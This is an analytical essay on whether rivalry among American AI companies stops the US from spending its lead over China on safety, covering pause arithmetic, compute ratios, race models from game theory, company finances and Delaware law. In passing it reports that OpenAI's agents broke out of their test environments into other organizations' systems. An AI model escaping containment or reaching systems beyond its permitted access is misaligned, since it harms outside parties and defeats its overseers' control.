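# Competition among American AI companies as an obstacle to spending a national lead

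## What is a national lead, and how much of it does one company hold?

Companies in the United States and China train the most capable AI models, and the American companies are ahead. The best known American companies are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Some leaders of the American frontier developers now want development to slow down because they doubt that anyone can yet control much stronger systems. The usual objection is that China would not slow down with them.

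One answer to the objection is that a country in front has time to spare. If American models are six months ahead, American developers could use part of that time to test their systems, fix the problems they find and secure their data centers against spies, and still be in front at the end. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the point in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*: "Every month of lead will matter for safety too." On this view, the most dangerous world is a close race in which each side drops its precautions for fear that the other will get there first. In a pair of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic adds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States has kept its advantage in computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, concludes that the country has room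 to slow down.

These arguments treat the lead as something "the US" or "America" has and could choose to use. But several companies train the American models, in competition with one another, and most of the distance to China does not belong to any one of them. It helps to have separate names for the two distances:

- The **national lead** is the time the best Chinese developer would need to reach the level of the best American one today.
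- The **domestic margin** is the time the second-best American developer would need to reach the level of the best one today.

**Spending a lead** means giving up some of the distance to a rival to gain time or resources for safety. A developer can pause work on stronger models, move staff and chips to safety research, or use *pacing*, which means continuing to develop more capable models but more slowly than it could.

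### What a pause buys

Suppose the national lead is six months and the domestic margin is one month. Suppose also that every developer, American or Chinese, improves its models at the same speed and none copies another. The leading American company then stops work on stronger models for three months while the others continue.

The American frontier does not move for the first month, while the runner-up closes its one-month gap with the leader. The runner-up then passes the leader, and by the end of the third month it has pushed the frontier two months beyond where the leader stopped. Without the pause the frontier would have advanced three months, so the pause has delayed it by one month. The best Chinese developer has meanwhile advanced three months, so the national lead has fallen from six months to five.

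If every American developer stops for the same three months, progress at the frontier is delayed by three months and the national lead falls from six months to three.

| After three months | Nobody stops | The leader stops alone | All American developers stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the American frontier | none | 1 month | 3 months |
| National lead | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Position of the company that led | 1 month ahead | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead |

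If the leader pauses alone for a time P, and the domestic margin is M, the American frontier slips by min(P, M), the smaller of the two. In the example, a year-long pause delays the frontier no more than a five-week one. If the company that pauses is not the leader, the frontier does not slip. If several leading companies pause together, M is the gap between the best of them and the best American developer that continues. The same limit applies to slowing down. A leader that runs at half speed for six months gives up three months of progress, but its rival passes it after two months, so the frontier slips by only one month.

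So the leading company in the example can spend one month of the six-month national lead. Only someone who can also stop the runner-up can spend the other five.

The assumption that both companies move at equal speed is probably false. If the runner-up moves at four-fifths of the leader's speed, it still reaches the stopped leader's level in a month, since that is what a one-month margin means. After that, the American frontier advances at the runner-up's slower pace until the leader resumes work and overtakes it. The delay therefore grows from one month to the full three months of the pause by the level the leader would otherwise have reached eight months after the pause began. If the runner-up is instead a quarter faster than the leader, it would have taken first place within five months anyway. The pause makes that happen sooner, and the delay shrinks from one month to nothing. A pause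 by the leader alone therefore delays the frontier most when the leader is well ahead or pulling away.

Copying shortens both the national lead and the domestic margin before anyone pauses, because a follower that can copy needs less time to catch up. The main method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. A state could also steal a model's weights (its trained parameters) or the algorithms behind it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close much of it overnight by copying.

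However, a copier also depends on the company it copies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal. A Chinese developer that relied entirely on copying could catch up during an American pause but could never pull ahead. The pause would take time to affect such a developer, though, because one that is six months behind still has six months of existing American work to learn from. A three-month pause would hardly slow it.

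In April testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) described large distillation campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Chinese labs copying its models, and said OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar ones. But Chan thought that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that the Chinese labs' published research shows real innovation. If Chan is right, the version of the example without copying is a better guide than the version in which China stalls as soon as America does.

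### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the national lead with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For example, three Chinese models released between September and December 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (145.3), Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (145.1) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (144.6), scored slightly below o3 (146.8), which OpenAI had released that April.

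That average covers three years, so it is a weak guide to any particular month. Later estimates are in the same range. Chan told the committee in April 2026 that China's top models lagged "by several months or more." The writer Dan Wang's November essay *America and China*, published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, put the gap between American and Chinese labs at six to nine months.

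According to Business Today (2026), however, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap had "effectively closed." The two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and Anthropic's best model was ahead by just 2.7 percent in March 2026. This contradicts Epoch's finding that no Chinese model has been in front. The choice of tests probably explains some of the conflict, and the units explain more of it. The 2.7 percent figure measures a difference in score, and a follower may need months to close even a small difference if scores rise slowly. A pause uses up time, so the estimates in months are the ones to use here, and they make the example's six-month lead a fair, slightly cautious figure.

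### How far apart the American companies are

The gaps between American companies are much smaller than the national lead and harder to measure. Before the releases of November 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the Epoch index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on the same index, or four months. At that rate of two points a month, OpenAI led Anthropic by roughly one month.

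On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 gave it a record score of 174 and put the previous high at 169, for GPT-6 Astra. That 169 is three points more than Lee had given the same model, so the measurement had moved by more than the gap between the two companies. A five-point lead should be worth about two and a half months, but this one lasted eight days. On November 17, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, listed Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra as roughly tied at the top of the index. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, also wrote that Astra matched Fable.

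OpenAI can't have done two and a half months of work in a week, so it must have had GPT-6.2 Astra close to ready when Fable 5.2 came out. The apparent lead was mostly the gap between two release dates. With the two companies level, M is zero, and a pause by either one alone would not delay the public frontier. If both paused, Google would soon catch up. Mowshowitz reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, one point behind Astra and four behind Fable.

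Which company leads is unclear. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of the Epoch index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering. The leader also changes over time. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI had Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 150. The uncertainty interval around Gemini's score was almost eight points wide, almost four times its lead over GPT-5.2.

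All of this concerns models that the public can use. Companies also have unreleased models, which can be a good deal stronger. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported that the startup's research system found the proof on the third day, running on an unreleased Anthropic model. OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model in late September over safety concerns. The true domestic margin might be several months or nothing, and public scores can't settle which. The companies can't be sure either, since each knows its own unreleased models but has to guess at everyone else's. Public scores also understate the national lead if American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do.

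### Computing power as the real lead

Parrack thinks the United States' multiyear lead in computing power, or *compute*, matters more than its few months' lead in research. Compute here means the chips that companies use to train models, run experiments and serve customers. The United States is estimated to have about nine times as much AI compute as China.

Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of total capacity and China 12 percent, or a little over 6 to 1. Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency puts the ratio at roughly 7 to 1, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at 10 to 1. Investment is also lopsided. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion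 in 2026 alone.

The next step goes from compute to speed. As AI systems do more of the work of AI research, a company with more chips can run more of these artificial researchers, and more experiments, at once. The national ratio overstates the effect, because no single company has all the chips. One leading American lab, Parrack estimates, has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research also parallelizes imperfectly, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so a 3.5-fold advantage in chips may yield research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. (That is close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87.)

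If the figure is right, the United States can give up part of its lead for safety and then regain it. It could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute, or use twice as much compute on research as China does, and devote the rest to safety and security. In the terms of the earlier example, research that runs 1.9 times as fast adds 0.9 months to the national lead every month, so American developers could make up for a joint three-month pause in a little over three months of normal work. Parrack gives two more reasons to think the country would lose little by slowing down. The first is that rushing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the scrapped release set OpenAI back by weeks to months, after its agents had broken out of their test environments and into other organizations' systems. The second is that even if the two countries' models did end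 up equal, the United States could use its nine times as many chips to run roughly nine times as many AI workers, in the economy or the military.

The speed advantage is the weak point. At a ratio of 1.9, the Chinese lag should grow by almost eleven months a year, but it has not done so since 2023. Chan suggests this is because Chinese labs have made their models more efficient and have probably also used smuggled chips, computing power overseas and distillation. The forecast could still come true, because it assumes that compute will matter more as AI takes over more of the research. But a country that relied on it to spend its lead would be betting that the future will differ from the past three years. Chan adds that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and robots than about reaching human-level AI first, and an American advantage in compute matters less in those areas.

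Dividing American compute among rivals creates a different problem, because a company that slows down can fall behind another American company even while its lead over China grows. If a leading American company moves half of its research compute to safety, and research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, the company slows to about 71 percent of its former speed. Its Chinese counterpart, with 3.5 times less compute, runs at about 53 percent of that speed, so the American company is still pulling away. It could move 70 percent of its research compute to safety before the two were level. But an American rival that started with the same compute and used all of it to build stronger models would gain 0.29 months on the company every month. A one-month lead over that rival would be gone in about three and a half months, and the company could lose customers and staff as a result.

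Dividing the lead among companies also wastes some compute, though less than one might expect. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that and still have about 17 times as much compute as China left over for deployment. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, a single American program that matched China's research would leave 8.5 units against China's 0.5. Four rival companies that each matched China separately would use 2 units between them, which would still leave the United States with 14 times as much as China. All four would have enough compute to keep pace with China, but none could risk slowing to that pace while the other three went as fast as they could.

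Parrack's first listed objection is that China might also pool its compute when the United States does not. The 3.5-to-1 ratio is between single labs. If the leading Chinese lab has less than about 29 percent of China's total (one part in 3.5), all of China's compute would exceed that of the leading American lab, whatever the national ratio. If both countries pooled all their compute, the American project would have nine times as much as the Chinese one. By the square-root rule, it would do research three times as fast, and it would have no domestic rival to overtake it.

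## What do models of races predict when rivals are both foreign and domestic?

The pause arithmetic relied on the assumption that the runner-up continues at full speed when the leader stops. Game theory provides a way to examine that assumption by treating each developer as a player that chooses its best move given what it expects the others to do. The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

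### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins.

The winner's AI works with probability s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the losing teams each get 1 − e, where e measures enmity. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ sets how much skill matters. If μ is small, a weak team can beat a strong one by dropping its precautions.

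Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

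With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose s = 1/5, and it is 80 percent. The paper's formulas for better-informed teams fill in the rest of this table:

| Chance of disaster when μ = 1 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
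| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows all of them | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams nearly always does. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team seldom beats a large field, so more teams can make the race safer. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut its own precautions.

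When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins. Its safety, s, is Δ/e (capped at 1), where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. At that level, the runner-up would have to take so much risk to win that it prefers to lose. If the second team is domestic, the leader's precautions therefore depend on its lead over a domestic rival. Say the American leader is 0.1 ahead of its American rival and 0.6 ahead of the best Chinese developer, with e = 1. It chooses s = 0.1, and disaster is 90 percent likely. If the two American companies acted as one, s would be 0.6 and the risk 40 percent. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but relaxing that assumption changes little here, because the Chinese developer would limit the leader's safety only if its enmity were more than six times the American rival's.

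### Two companies, two games

In this model the teams choose once and cannot make deals. To see when a deal would hold, take two American companies, A and B, that can each pace or race. A's payoff comes first:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A earns more by racing whether B races (2 rather than 0) or not (5 rather than 4). The same is true of B, so both race and get 2 each, though each would get 4 if neither raced. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and some of the 2026 appeals for a joint slowdown describe the industry this way.

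A *stag hunt* is a milder problem. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each hunts the stag if he trusts the other to do the same. Similarly, a company still does best to race if its rival races, but it does better to pace itself if its rival will too.

Any of three changes turns the first game into the second:

- **A penalty.** Racing costs the company that does it 1.5, for example through a fine.
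- **Verification.** Inspectors catch a secret racer half the time, early enough for the other company to start racing too, which leaves both with 2.
- **A shared loss.** If anyone races, there is a risk of an accident with an expected cost of 2 to each company.

| A's payoff | Original game | Penalty | Verification | Shared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A races, B paces | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
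| Both race | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| A paces, B races | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| How likely B must be to pace before A will | never enough | over 50% | over 67% | over 67% |

A penalty above 2 would go further and make pacing the best choice whatever the other company did. A bigger accident would not have this effect, because the accident happens whether one company races or both do. Making it bigger lowers the payoff of every outcome except joint pacing, so a company that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker version of this result, in which the players race however large the catastrophe is. The conclusion changes if a second racer adds to the danger, because a company can then reduce its own risk by pacing.

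The last row of the table uses a rule from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A company should cooperate when doing so has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. From this they derive five conditions that favor cooperation, and four of them correspond to numbers in the original game:

- **High trust:** each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
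- **Shared upside:** joint cooperation pays well (the 4).
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone loses little (the 0).
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation (the 5).
- **Shared downside:** everyone does badly if nobody cooperates (the 2).

Repeated interaction also helps cooperation, because a company that cheats loses the other's cooperation later. This can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma look more like a stag hunt. But Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. They also expect cooperation to be harder when the frontrunners are close, since each then has more to gain by cheating. That warning applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were roughly level in November 2026.

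### Which game are the companies in?

In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the answer depends on how dangerous racing is. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

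When the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing and would not want to, because both earn more by racing together than by pacing together. The public may want them to slow down, but the firms have no dilemma. Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but all-out racing is not.

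In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, between the two. Two level firms would earn 0.400 each by pacing together and 0.345 each by racing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival never does, it gets only 0.340, so it races too. Each firm ends up with about a seventh less than it would have earned by pacing together, and neither can avoid that loss alone.

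All of this assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. If new models stay hidden until release, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, the lead is worth having even though the rival then races. At moderate hazard, a long delay turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's models, training and safety practices. They name METR, a research group that tests AI systems, as a candidate.

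This need not contradict the 2013 result that information is dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't respond to what those rivals then do. Here, a firm learns that its rival has sped up and can respond.

Stopping a race also requires trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent, each firm learns of a rival's stop only after a delay, and each suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms almost always stop. Faster detection can backfire at moderate trust, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

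There is a little evidence on how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and once both sides had chosen it, they tended to keep choosing it. Players stuck in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt would behave this way. However, unsafe choices in the experiment endangered only the player who made them.

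### Companies inside countries

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Formal models usually cover only one. For example, the main players in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, are the United States and China, so the model treats each country as a single actor. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how states could signal restraint, acknowledges that in the United States, companies currently seem the most motivated and able to build powerful AI.

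The payoff table can also account for a Chinese developer close behind A and B. If both companies pace, the Chinese developer takes the lead, and each company's payoff falls by K, from 4 to 4 − K. If either company races, America stays ahead and the payoffs don't change. In the shared-loss version, where racing against a pacing rival yields 3, any K above 1 therefore makes racing the better choice and brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

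A long national lead makes K small, but it doesn't change the payoffs for racing against a domestic rival or being left behind by one. Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma would still be in it if China were ten years behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies citing foreign rivalry when they ask for lighter regulation at home. In the terms of the table, they are arguing that K is large, but the domestic problem remains even if they are wrong.

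Two linked papers by the economist Li Gan come closer to modeling both foreign and domestic rivalry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies several American labs with no foreign rival. The labs compete for a commercial prize during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

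In the paper's model, a lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces risk by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of finishing a month earlier and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, the threshold is 8.3 percent a month. If the industry acted as one, the threshold would be r, or 0.25 percent. Most of the difference comes from the prize term, κ(N − 1)π. The rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds.

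In one model, three racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With two labs, it takes 28 months and the risk is 53 percent. With four or five, it takes 15 months and the risk is 81 percent. If all the labs follow the shared rule that is best for them, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent. If only one of the three slows to that pace, the others slow only partly and the risk is still 57 percent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms adds danger. In its model, total resources are fixed and competition shifts them from safety to speed.

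A government considering a 69-month takeoff would have to ask what China would do in the meantime. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies the same takeoff model to two countries, each acting as a single developer, with the follower six months behind. The follower does its own research and copies the leader. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. In this model, a leader that stops completely stays ahead for 12 months.

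A leader can keep its lead for much longer by slowing down than by stopping. It only has to outpace the follower's own research, which runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. To do that, it needs to put roughly 0.85 percent of its compute into making models more capable. Under the 69-month rule, it could put in only 0.06 percent, so the follower would overtake it. At 0.85 percent, the leading country still finishes first, after 47 months.

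Together, the two papers suggest that the national lead would let America stretch the takeoff from 18 months to as much as 47, but that competing labs would use none of the extra time. The 47-month limit is uncertain because it depends on the follower getting about four fifths of its initial progress from copying, a share that Gan inferred from an assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. If Chan is right that Chinese labs are real innovators, the true limit is lower.

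In the same model, a pause by the leading country alone reduces risk almost as much as a pause by both. The global chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader pauses for a year and 27 percent if both do. But this result assumes that the first country to finish also makes the other's AI safe. If each country's program stays dangerous until it is complete, even a two-year pause by both leaves the risk at 79 percent.

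### Where the models are weakest

The 2013 model assumes that a single winner takes everything, which doesn't describe the current market well. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, held a clear lead for eight days. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants often beat pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research, and that the race may have no finish line.

Gan models a less decisive contest, in which a one-month lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to 35 percent. The labs still race, but that isn't much of a finding, because the paper assumes how fast they race and then calculates how decisive the contest must be to explain that speed. When the contest is half as decisive, the takeoff lasts 29 months and the risk falls to 49 percent. The prediction that labs race too fast therefore holds in a less decisive contest, but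 the size of the problem is mostly a guess. An early lead could matter far more than it does today if AI systems do the research that produces their successors (recursive self-improvement), or if the market is large enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching their goal has negative expected value.

**In the models, safety always slows a team down.** Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model subtracts safety from capability one for one. It does include cases where recklessness gains little. With two teams, no information and e = 1, both choose complete safety once μ reaches 2. But some precautions save more time than they take, as the weeks or months OpenAI lost after its agents escaped their test environments suggest. A company will take those even in a prisoner's dilemma. The models apply mainly to precautions that set a company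 back, such as not training a stronger model that customers would pay for.

Safety work can also lead labs to advance capabilities faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. The risk still falls from 75 to 54 percent, but the same safety share under a common rule would lower it to 4 percent.

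**Everyone agrees about the risk.** I think this is the most damaging assumption.

It is also the one that real companies most clearly break. Gan takes the 75 percent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and notes that the median answer in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10 percent.

In the shared-loss game, suppose A puts the expected loss from an accident at 2 and B puts it at 0.5. B then expects 4.5 from racing against a pacing rival and 4 from pacing, so it races. A knows this and races too, although it would have paced with a rival that shared its estimate. One confident company is therefore enough to make both race, and to its rivals it looks the same as the "crazy type" that never stops.

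Verification can still hold B to a deal if B prefers joint pacing to joint racing. If B thinks the danger is so small that everyone profits from racing, it has no reason to sign, and there would be no deal to verify. Only a penalty that applies whether or not B signs would change its choice.

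## What does a company lose by slowing down?

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above were illustrations. A real company that slows down alone risks losing customers, the revenue that pays for its next model, the confidence of investors and lenders, and some of its researchers. The size of the loss matters because a company that can withstand it can pause without first making a deal with its rivals. OpenAI provided a partial test in 2026, when it twice stopped training its strongest models and then scrapped a release.

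### Customers and revenue

Businesses switch easily between AI companies. Among American firms that buy their AI tools through Ramp, a corporate card company, Anthropic had 41 percent of the market in May and OpenAI had 39 percent (Begeek, *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels*, 2026). Newer Ramp data, reported in August, showed OpenAI catching up (Kitson, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, 2026).

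Software developers can switch faster still. Many of them reach AI models through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, tracks their spending there. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September and tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's general test at 40 percent of the cost per task. Nineteen days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which did most tasks about as well as Fable 5.1 for 40 percent of its price. In its fourth week Opus 5.5 took 33.4 percent of spending on OpenRouter. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and after about two weeks it had only 5.9 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its release.

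OpenRouter's users probably switch more readily than most customers, since people use OpenRouter because it makes switching easy. Consumers seem to switch less. ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in early December, even as OpenAI's sales stalled.

Those sales help pay for the next model. OpenAI had expected its annualized revenue (a recent period's sales projected over a full year) to rise from about $50 billion at the end of September to at least $70 billion by the end of December. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20 percent below plan. Anthropic's rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October.

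A company that falls behind can catch up, though. Google led the Epoch index at the end of 2025, had fallen well behind by September 2026, and was close to the front again by November, after releasing several Gemini 4 models in little more than a month. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a large advertising business that can pay for a bad year in AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business outside AI.

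### Investors and lenders

OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from operations last quarter, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). Its revenue for the third quarter was only about $10 billion. It now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and by November 6 it had raised about $11 billion.

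None of this means a few weeks' pause would bankrupt OpenAI. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it could spend all of that, the full amount would cover more than three years at the 2027 rate.

The companies that build for OpenAI are more exposed. Oracle has borrowed heavily to supply computing power under a contract worth about $300 billion, and Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of credit for a data center in Ohio that OpenAI is renting. Huxiu reports that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record on December 4, as worries about OpenAI's finances grew. Interest on a data center is due even if no one is training a model there. The same applies to the $650 billion that the big technology companies planned to spend in 2026. A developer that pauses training can still use the chips to serve customers or do safety research,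 but its backers lent expecting rapid growth.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised $81 billion, or almost $120 billion including a simultaneous private share sale. Anthropic keeps that money even if its share price falls, but a lower price would make it more expensive to raise more and would reduce the value of employees' shares. The shares stood 45 percent above the offer price on December 4, so there is a lot to lose. Nobody knows how shareholders would react to a long pause, since Anthropic has been public for only a few weeks.

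OpenAI, which plans to list in 2027, is already under pressure not to slow down. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in early December that until the listing the company would judge itself mainly by "time-discounted revenue" and no longer by its number of users. Under that measure, a dollar counts for less the later it arrives, so delaying a product lowers the score even if the product eventually sells just as well.

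A slowdown could also hurt people who own no shares in a frontier developer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market now depends on expectations of AI growth. On the day of the report about OpenAI's sales, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12 percent. Nvidia fell 8 percent, although it also had other problems that week.

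### Researchers

Researchers have professional reasons to prefer the leading company, which can offer them the strongest models and plenty of computing power. At OpenAI in October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at public prices, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. A pause that cut off those tools would make the job less attractive, and a fall in the company's valuation would reduce researchers' pay.

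But some researchers want a slowdown. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. A company that refused ever to slow down might lose some of them. The petition doesn't show that they would stay with a company that paused alone, since its signatories accept that no single lab can realistically do so under "intense competitive pressure." Any estimate of how many people a pause would drive away would be a guess.

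### Does corporate law require speed?

Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, gives directors wide discretion over how much profit to pursue and how quickly. Directors owe a *duty of care*, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a *duty of loyalty*, which means acting in good faith for the company and not for themselves. If they meet both duties, courts apply the *business judgment rule*, which means they presume that the decision was reasonable and don't ask whether another would have earned more. A board that stopped training because its agents had hacked another company could easily defend the decision as a way to avoid lawsuits and keep customers.

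The Delaware Court of Chancery set a limit on directors' discretion in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The two men who controlled Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, had adopted a takeover defense to protect the site's community-minded culture, and eBay, a minority shareholder, sued. The court struck down the defense because directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not openly pursue a policy of not maximizing its value for shareholders. The board of such a company can pause for safety, but it should be able to explain how the pause helps the business in the long run.

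The law can also punish neglect of safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's directors might face a similar claim if they had no way of learning about escaped agents, though shareholders seldom win these cases.

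OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom than Alphabet because both are *public benefit corporations*. The directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore openly give up profit for safety, but they can also decide that the balance favors speed.

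Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need either 2 percent or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion when it listed, and 2 percent of that is $30 billion. Listing therefore cut the stake needed for a lawsuit from billions of dollars to $2 million. Winning would still be hard, whether the suit challenged caution or haste, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

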